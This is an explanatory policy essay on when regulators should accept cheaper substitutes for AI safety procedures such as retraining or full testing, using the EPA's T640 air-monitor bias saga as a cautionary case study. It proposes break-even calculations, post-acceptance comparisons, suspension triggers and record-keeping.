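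A regulator can often decide using ranges rather than precise estimates. Suppose it thinks that between 1% and 20% of models are unsafe, and that the substitute misses between 5 and 40 percentage points more of them than retraining does. The additional chance of a false acceptance is then between 0.05% and 8%, and the break-even harm is between $1.2 billion and $196 billion. The regulator can still accept the substitute if the worst plausible harm is $50 million, and refuse it if the harm could be $1 trillion. It needs better estimates only for harms in between, and can ask the developer to pay for those estimates.

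In the original example, a regulator that insists on retraining is acting as though a false acceptance costs at least $4.9 billion, even if it has never estimated that cost.

### Harms without a price

Leaving a harm out of the calculation often means counting it as zero in practice, even when people leave it out because they object to putting a price on death or the exposure of someone's medical history. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) describes an EPA proposal to relax pollution controls at facilities that sterilise products with ethylene oxide, which causes cancer. The agency estimated the industry's savings but declined to put a figure on the health benefits that people would lose.

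Putting a price on harm can also show how much harm the public would bear for a given saving. Harrill's slides use $8.8 million per death. At that price, the $4.9 billion break-even point equals about 560 deaths. With a 2% additional chance of a false acceptance, a regulator at the break-even point would accept about 11 additional deaths on average to save $98 million. Many people would reject that trade, and they can do so more effectively when the regulator states it openly. The regulator can also set a limit on deaths or disclosures that applies however large the saving, and use the formula only below that limit.

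### Harms that nobody can undo

A false acceptance does less harm if someone notices it soon and the developer can withdraw the model. At $50 million of harm a month, an error that lasts three months costs $150 million, while one that lasts five years costs $3 billion. If the developer has published the model's parameters, it can't withdraw them.

Irreversible harm also justifies more caution than the formula suggests. A regulator that refuses an approximate procedure today can accept it next year, when it has better evidence, but it can't take back a published model. It should therefore require the saving to exceed the expected harm by a wide margin, especially if that evidence is likely to come soon.

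Supporters of the *precautionary principle* go further. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Value of Information* quotes the version in the Rio Declaration, a 1992 international statement on the environment. Under this version, governments shouldn't use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone protection against serious or irreversible damage. This is a good argument against waiting for perfect evidence of danger, but cost still matters, since the same passage specifies "cost-effective measures". The principle can also favour a quick substitute over an eight-year study, because waiting for the study postpones protection too.

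### When the firm saves and others bear the risk

In the formula, a dollar saved by the developer counts the same as a dollar of harm to a patient. A substitute can therefore pass even if the developer gets all the benefit and patients bear all the risk. Some of the saving may reach customers through lower prices, but the people in the training data may not be customers.

The regulator could make the developer pay for the risk it creates, through insurance or a compensation fund. If a false acceptance would do $1 billion of harm, the extra 2% chance adds $20 million in expected harm. The developer could pay that and still save $78 million. If it refuses, or can't find an insurer, the regulator has learned something about how far the developer trusts its own estimates. Compensation works much less well for harms that money can't repair, so it should supplement a ceiling on harm and not replace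 it.

### When the gold standard is too expensive to use

Developers may not carry out the reference procedure even if the regulator insists, though the comparison so far has assumed they will. EPA's *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP* reports that less than a quarter of chemicals in commerce have traditional toxicity data or data from studies of people. The agency's 2023 draft found that only 1.8% of the chemicals in active US commerce had a published health assessment from the EPA or its sister agency for toxic substances. Most companies without such data aren't breaking a rule, because US law doesn't require particular toxicity studies for industrial chemicals. But the figures suggest that expensive procedures rarely get done unless someone is forced to do them.

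Suppose that developers who don't retrain do nothing, so that all their unsafe models reach the public. If a fraction *c* of developers comply, a rule that demands retraining misses

10% × *c* + 100% × (1 − *c*)

of unsafe models. At 50% compliance that is 55%, far worse than the 30% that the substitute would miss if everyone used it. Unless about 78% of developers comply, demanding the more accurate procedure leaves the public less safe, even before counting its cost.

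A developer could abuse this argument by refusing to retrain and then citing its own refusal as a reason for a softer rule. The argument is also weaker for the largest AI models, because a few wealthy companies are much easier to supervise than the makers of tens of thousands of chemicals. A regulator should try enforcement before concluding that compliance is impossible.

### Four decisions

The figures in the table are invented, but they show how much the answer can change from one case to another.

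| Case | Saving that counts | Extra chance of false acceptance | Break-even harm | Can anyone undo a mistake? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's erasure request | $98 million | 100% at worst | $98 million | The developer can repair the model but not recall a leaked letter | Accept approximate unlearning if the law allows it |
| Unlawfully obtained dataset | None | Any | None | The developer can retrain later but keeps its gains until then | Require exact unlearning |
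| Dangerous capability before the release of a model's parameters | $98 million | 2% | $4.9 billion | No | Refuse the substitute |
| Minor update to a model that the developer hosts | $2 million | 0.05% | $4 billion | Usually, by restoring the earlier version | Accept lighter testing |

For one person's erasure request, a leak would have to do $98 million of harm to justify the extra cost of retraining, even if the letter were certain to leak after an edit and certain not to after retraining. The result changes if 1,000 patients ask, because one training run can serve them all. If the edit left 10% of their letters extractable, retraining would be worthwhile once a leak did $980,000 of harm to each patient whose letter leaked. The authority should therefore add up all the requests that one run could satisfy, because if it considered them one at a time, it would always choose the edit, however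 many patients were affected.

A regulator that wants to take away what a developer gained from an unlawfully obtained dataset shouldn't count the developer's savings from avoiding retraining as a benefit. Doing so would also weaken the deterrent. A developer that gains $50 million from the data and pays $2 million for an edit when caught is still $48 million ahead. If it has to spend $100 million on retraining, it loses $50 million.

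**A dangerous capability.** Suppose one in a hundred wrongly released models leads to an attack that kills a million people. At $8.8 million per death, the average harm of a false acceptance is $88 billion, far above the break-even points for both the substitute and two-stage testing. Retraining on filtered data is the best of the three, but in this example it still leaves a 1% chance of releasing an unsafe model, or $880 million of expected harm. So the regulator should also consider a fourth option, in which the developer keeps the parameters private and offers the model only through its own service.

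Suppose one minor update in 1,000 makes a safe model unsafe, and lighter testing misses half of the cases that full testing would catch. Lighter testing then adds a 0.05% chance of a false acceptance, which a saving of $2 million justifies unless the harm exceeds $4 billion. Full testing would also delay the update, which may fix a security flaw. But a developer that releases 50 such updates a year adds about a 2.5% chance of a false acceptance over the year, slightly more than the substitute for retraining added in the original example. The regulator should therefore limit the yearly total as well as judge each update separately.

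## Monitoring, correcting and withdrawing an acceptance

Regulators accept substitutes based on limited trials, and wide use can reveal errors that the trials missed. This happened with the Teledyne T640, an air monitor that the EPA approved in 2016. The agency approved a correction in 2023 and rewrote seven years of the monitor's data in 2024. In 2026, state agencies were still complaining that the monitor read too high.

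### How the EPA tests a continuous monitor

The T640 measures fine particles, which are no more than 2.5 micrometres across and can get deep into the lungs. In the reference procedure, a pump draws air through a filter for 24 hours, and a laboratory weighs the filter before and after. Georgia EPD (2026), the state of Georgia's environmental regulator, calls this the "gold standard". But the procedure gives only one figure a day, and only after someone has collected and weighed the filter. The T640 calculates the particles' mass from how they scatter light, so it can report every hour.

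To get a continuous monitor approved, the manufacturer runs it beside filter samplers at four or more sites and collects at least 23 valid sets of samples per season. It plots the monitor's readings against the filter results and fits a straight line. The line's slope must be within 0.10 of 1, and its intercept within 2 micrograms per cubic metre of zero. The minimum correlation is 0.93 to 0.95, depending on how much the pollution varied.

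Correlation measures only whether two sets of readings rise and fall together. A monitor that read exactly 20% high every day would have a perfect correlation, but it would fail the test because its slope would be 1.20. The T640 passed the test and then read about 20% high in use.

The small size of the test may be part of the explanation. A manufacturer can pass with roughly a hundred days of data from four places, which may include very little wildfire smoke or other unusual pollution. The EPA also audits sites around the country with its own portable filter samplers. According to EPA (2024), the T640 read high in these audits too, but by less than when compared with the state agencies' own samplers, so some of the 20% may come from everyday filter samplers reading low.

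Georgia EPD argues that the T640 should still match the everyday samplers. Most of the health studies behind the legal limit used those samplers, so if they read 10% low, the limit is 10% lower than it would otherwise have been. This is a good argument for monitors used to determine whether an area meets the limit, but a weaker one for monitors used to inform people how much smoke they are breathing.

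### Early warnings and rapid growth

State agencies reported data from about 30 of these monitors in 2017 and about 400 in 2023. They liked the hourly readings and low maintenance, but almost from the start they noticed the bias, which was worse in smoke.

Oregon put six of the monitors into service in 2018 and 2019 and found that they read 20–70% higher than other instruments beside them. The region's air agencies said that Oregon had to accept the biased data for the town of Klamath Falls, which was trying to get its pollution below the limit, and that the town's efforts "were seemingly invalidated". NR3 Coalition's *Request for Correction under the Information Quality Act* (2026), a complaint to the EPA from a group of manufacturers and other industries, quotes their account.

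In March 2022, the EPA's scientific advisers told the agency that it needed to address the T640's bias. They suggested letting states develop their own corrections, or tightening the test that new monitors have to pass. By then the T640 had been in use for five years. Its approval had not set a level of error at which agencies had to stop installing more of them.

### A correction that needed its own test

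Teledyne, the manufacturer, developed a correction by comparing several years of its monitors' readings with those of filter samplers at the same sites. The EPA approved it in April 2023. In May 2024, the EPA's *Update of PM2.5 Data From T640/T640X PM Mass Monitors* announced that the agency was also applying the correction to all earlier fine-particle data from these monitors, back to 2017.

The correction depends on temperature. At 20 °C or below, it multiplies readings of up to 10 micrograms per cubic metre by about 0.81 and subtracts 1.861 from higher ones. Above 20 °C, it multiplies readings of up to 5 micrograms by the same factor and subtracts 0.925 from higher ones. The table uses the same units and applies the correction to an imaginary monitor that always reads 20% high.

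| True level | Uncorrected reading | Corrected, at 20 °C or below | Corrected, above 20 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.6 | 7.8 (2% low) | 8.7 (8% high) |
| 20 | 24 | 22.1 (11% high) | 23.1 (15% high) |
| 50 | 60 | 58.1 (16% high) | 59.1 (18% high) |

Real monitors don't have such a regular error, and the EPA found that the bias was larger in cooler weather. But the table shows the formula's main weakness, which is that it subtracts a fixed amount from high readings, while Georgia EPD found that the correction needed keeps growing as pollution rises. The formula therefore falls furthest short on the most polluted days. It also has no term for smoke, although EPA and Forest Service researchers had reported in 2023 that smoke could make the T640 read much too high or much too low.

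Georgia EPD checked the corrected data against filter samplers at 217 sites across the country, using 68,096 pairs of readings from 2018 to 2023. The monitors still read 6.4% high on average, and at 68 sites the bias was over 10%, according to the NR3 Coalition. So the correction removed roughly two thirds of the original error, which supports the EPA's claim that many more sites now met its accuracy goals, but it didn't make the monitor equivalent everywhere.

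Georgia's own proposal, to cut every reading by a little under a fifth, left only a few sites with a bias above 10%. It looks like the better correction. But both corrections came from data that overlapped with the data in this comparison, so a regulator should see how each performs in later years before adopting either.

The coalition complains that the EPA never published an independent evaluation of Teledyne's formula. In its replies to public comments, EPA (2024) relied mostly on Teledyne's analysis, along with preliminary checks of its own. The formula was a trade secret during the public comment period. Teledyne agreed to release it after many commenters objected, and the EPA published it in May 2024, two months after comments closed.

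Once Georgia had the formula, it repeated the EPA's calculations and found mistakes. Some came from improper rounding, and others from confusing "less than" with "less than or equal to". The mistakes changed some readings by up to 1 microgram. Georgia could check the calculations because the EPA had kept the original readings alongside the corrected ones.

The correction may also have caused errors in individual monitors. Shelby County, Tennessee, reported that one of its monitors developed a significant bias after staff installed the new software, and the county eventually replaced the monitor.

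### Why the error mattered more after 2024

In February 2024 the EPA lowered the annual limit for fine particles from 12.0 to 9.0 micrograms per cubic metre. If a town's true level is 8.0 and its monitor reads 20% high, the monitor shows 9.6, which is under the old limit but over the new one. Even a 6.4% bias would put a town's reading over the new limit if its true level were between about 8.5 and 9.0.

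A town that breaks the limit faces stricter controls on its existing factories and on permits for new ones. The correction alone could change whether a town breaks the limit. A map in *PM Data Analysis*, a set of EPA slides (Gantt, 2024), shows how far the figure that is compared with the limit falls, in categories from under a quarter of a microgram to more than 1 microgram.

Correcting the T640's readings too far would lead regulators to declare polluted air clean. Some commenters told the EPA that certain filter samplers report too little pollution. The agency replied that this was outside the scope of its decision, so it remains unclear how much of the gap between the T640 and the filter samplers comes from error in the T640.

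### The dispute in 2026

In its January 2026 complaint, the NR3 Coalition asked the EPA to commission an independent review, test future monitors in heavy smoke before approving them, and stop using T640 data in decisions that impose costs. The coalition's members would save money if the readings fell, but its main evidence came from state agencies with no such interest.

AAPCA, those agencies' association, backed the central point in March. Its *RFC 26002* (2026) reports that state and local programmes were invalidating T640 measurements and moving away from the monitor, and that the association had heard nothing from Teledyne about further work on the bias. The letter adds that agencies generally have only the EPA's approval to assure them of a monitor's performance.

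Georgia has gone back to filter samplers for judging compliance at almost all its T640 sites and keeps the T640s as secondary instruments. It is also looking for the cause of the error. The manual requires the monitor to dry incoming air to 35% relative humidity. From January to July 2025, a T640 at that setting read 14.6% high, while one set to 5% read 15.0% low. Early results at 20% look better than at 35%. Moisture on the particles may therefore explain much of the bias, and changing the humidity setting may work better than adjusting the readings afterwards.

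The EPA's web page for the complaint, *RFC 26002* (2026), listed no reply when the agency last updated it in March. The T640 was still an approved method for fine particles when Georgia wrote to the EPA in April. EPA's *List of Designated Reference and Equivalent Methods* (2026), issued in July, still includes the larger version of the monitor for coarser particles. It also includes another manufacturer's new optical monitor for fine particles, which the agency approved that month.

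The courts have made the accuracy of the data more urgent. In June, a federal appeals court upheld the PM2.5 limit of 9.0 µg/m³ (Dix 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Annual PM2.5 NAAQS Revision to 9.0 µg/m³*). In July, a judge ordered the EPA to decide by early February 2027 which areas exceed the limit, using air quality data through 2025 (Guillén 2026, *Judge gives EPA deadline to issue PM2.5 designations*). The agency gave notice of its intended decisions on 2 October (EPA, *Particle Pollution Designations for the 2024 Revised Annual PM2.5 NAAQS*).

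The error came to light because filter samplers were still running beside many of the new monitors. It also helped that the error was expensive for industry. If the T640 had read 20% low, factories would have had no reason to complain, and residents would have had no way to tell. With AI, a substitute that errs towards passing unsafe models saves the developer money, so the regulator can't count on the developer to report the problem and has to arrange its own comparisons with the gold standard when it grants the acceptance.

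### A stated scope and a slow start

The EPA's approvals are specific. The entry for the larger T640 gives the air flow, the inlet, the part that conditions the air and the manual that users must follow. According to the list, an approval may no longer apply if the maker or a user modifies the method.

An acceptance of an AI safety procedure should be at least as specific. For the hospital's letters, it should specify the exact model version, the editing method, the kind of data removed, and the filters and tools around the model. It should also specify who has access to the model, because publishing its parameters would require stronger evidence.

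The regulator should also limit how widely the developer can use the substitute before the first review. An authority could let a developer use an approximate edit for its first 20 erasure requests, then examine the results before allowing more. The EPA could similarly have required a filter sampler beside every T640 until the first few dozen had run for a year. This would have cost much less than correcting 400 monitors.

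### Comparisons after acceptance

Independent testers can repeat the planted-letter test for unlearning every year, comparing a small model edited to forget the letters with one trained without them. For distillation, they can attack the small student and the small filtered reference again. If they use the latest methods each time, they will find out whether new attacks have made an old result obsolete.

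Sampled evaluation is easier to check, because the regulator can choose some models for fuller testing. It should choose them at random after the developer has submitted its results, so that the developer can't give those models special preparation. Suppose a developer releases 50 minor updates a year with lighter testing, and an auditor fully tests five. If ten of the 50 have a fault that only full testing finds, the auditor has a 69% chance of catching at least one. If only one update has the fault, the chance is 10%. Random checks can therefore reveal a general weakness in the lighter tests, but they will usually miss a single bad update.

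Frequent comparisons also produce false alarms. If each comparison has a 5% chance of failing a sound substitute, monthly comparisons will fail it at least once in 46% of years. Requiring two failures in a row reduces this to under 3% but delays action by a month. That delay is acceptable when an average has risen slightly, but not when a model has just given someone instructions for making a nerve agent.

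The developer should supply fresh evidence after each modification, including further training, compression, a new tool or a repair. Someone other than the developer should test each repair on cases not used to design it. The regulator should publish the method before asking for comments.

### Triggers for suspension and withdrawal

If a regulator waits until a problem appears to decide how much error is too much, it will face pressure from everyone who already depends on the substitute. Abrupt withdrawal can also do harm. If the EPA had cancelled the T640's approval overnight in 2023, many places would have lost their main measurement of fine particles. Regulators need intermediate steps, such as the corrected, single-site use that Method 301 allows. The table gives invented triggers for the hospital's letters.

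| What happens | What follows |
|---|---|
| One comparison exceeds the margin | The testers repeat it within a month, using new prompts |
| Two comparisons in a row exceed it | The developer can't use the edit for new requests until it has a correction that independent testers have checked |
| Someone extracts a removed letter | The developer blocks the output at once, finds the cause and retests every letter it removed in the same way |
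| The developer skips a comparison or withholds the data | The regulator treats the comparison as failed |
| Six months pass without a successful correction | The acceptance ends, and the developer must retrain by a date fixed in advance |

The acceptance should also expire after a set period, such as two years, unless the developer applies to renew it and shows that the substitute still works. Without an expiry date, the regulator would have to prove that it doesn't.

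### What state laws will bring to light

Some state laws will provide evidence that a regulator can use. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a limit of 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at about the same time. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

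When a regulator accepts a procedure, it could require the developer to send it a copy of any incident report, and a relevant incident could trigger a review of the acceptance. This would be most useful for dangerous capabilities. California's law covers catastrophic risks, so a leaked hospital letter almost certainly wouldn't count as a reportable incident, and a data protection authority would need its own reporting rule.

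Incident reports also can't replace comparisons with the gold standard. A monitor that reads 20% high every day never causes a reportable incident, and neither does an edited model that leaks slightly more than it should. An annual audit is more likely to find such an error, provided the auditor tests the substitute. The regulator should specify those tests in the acceptance, because an auditor who only checks that the developer followed its own written policy could pass a substitute that has stopped working.

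### Models approved in the meantime

A regulator may have accepted dozens of models using a substitute procedure before it finds a fault in that procedure. It should keep a register of these models, with the version, evidence and date for each, so that it can recheck the most dangerous ones first. The EPA could correct its old data because it knew which readings had come from a T640 monitor. It also let states ask to keep the original figures for a site if they could show that those figures were more accurate there.

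The developer should keep the test transcripts, the training log and a copy of each accepted model. Keeping the original model is harder to justify in the hospital's case, because it still contains the letters. The developer could instead keep the small models with planted letters, which expose no real patient. If the authority needs the original for a later comparison, an independent auditor could hold an encrypted copy and delete it on a fixed date.

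Georgia could return to filter samplers quickly because the equipment and the laboratories still existed. A developer needs a similar fallback. It should keep a clean list of its training data and show that it could pay for retraining. For minor updates, it should keep the last fully tested version ready to restore. These measures don't help once a developer has published a model's parameters, so the regulator should complete the comparisons and any trial period before publication.
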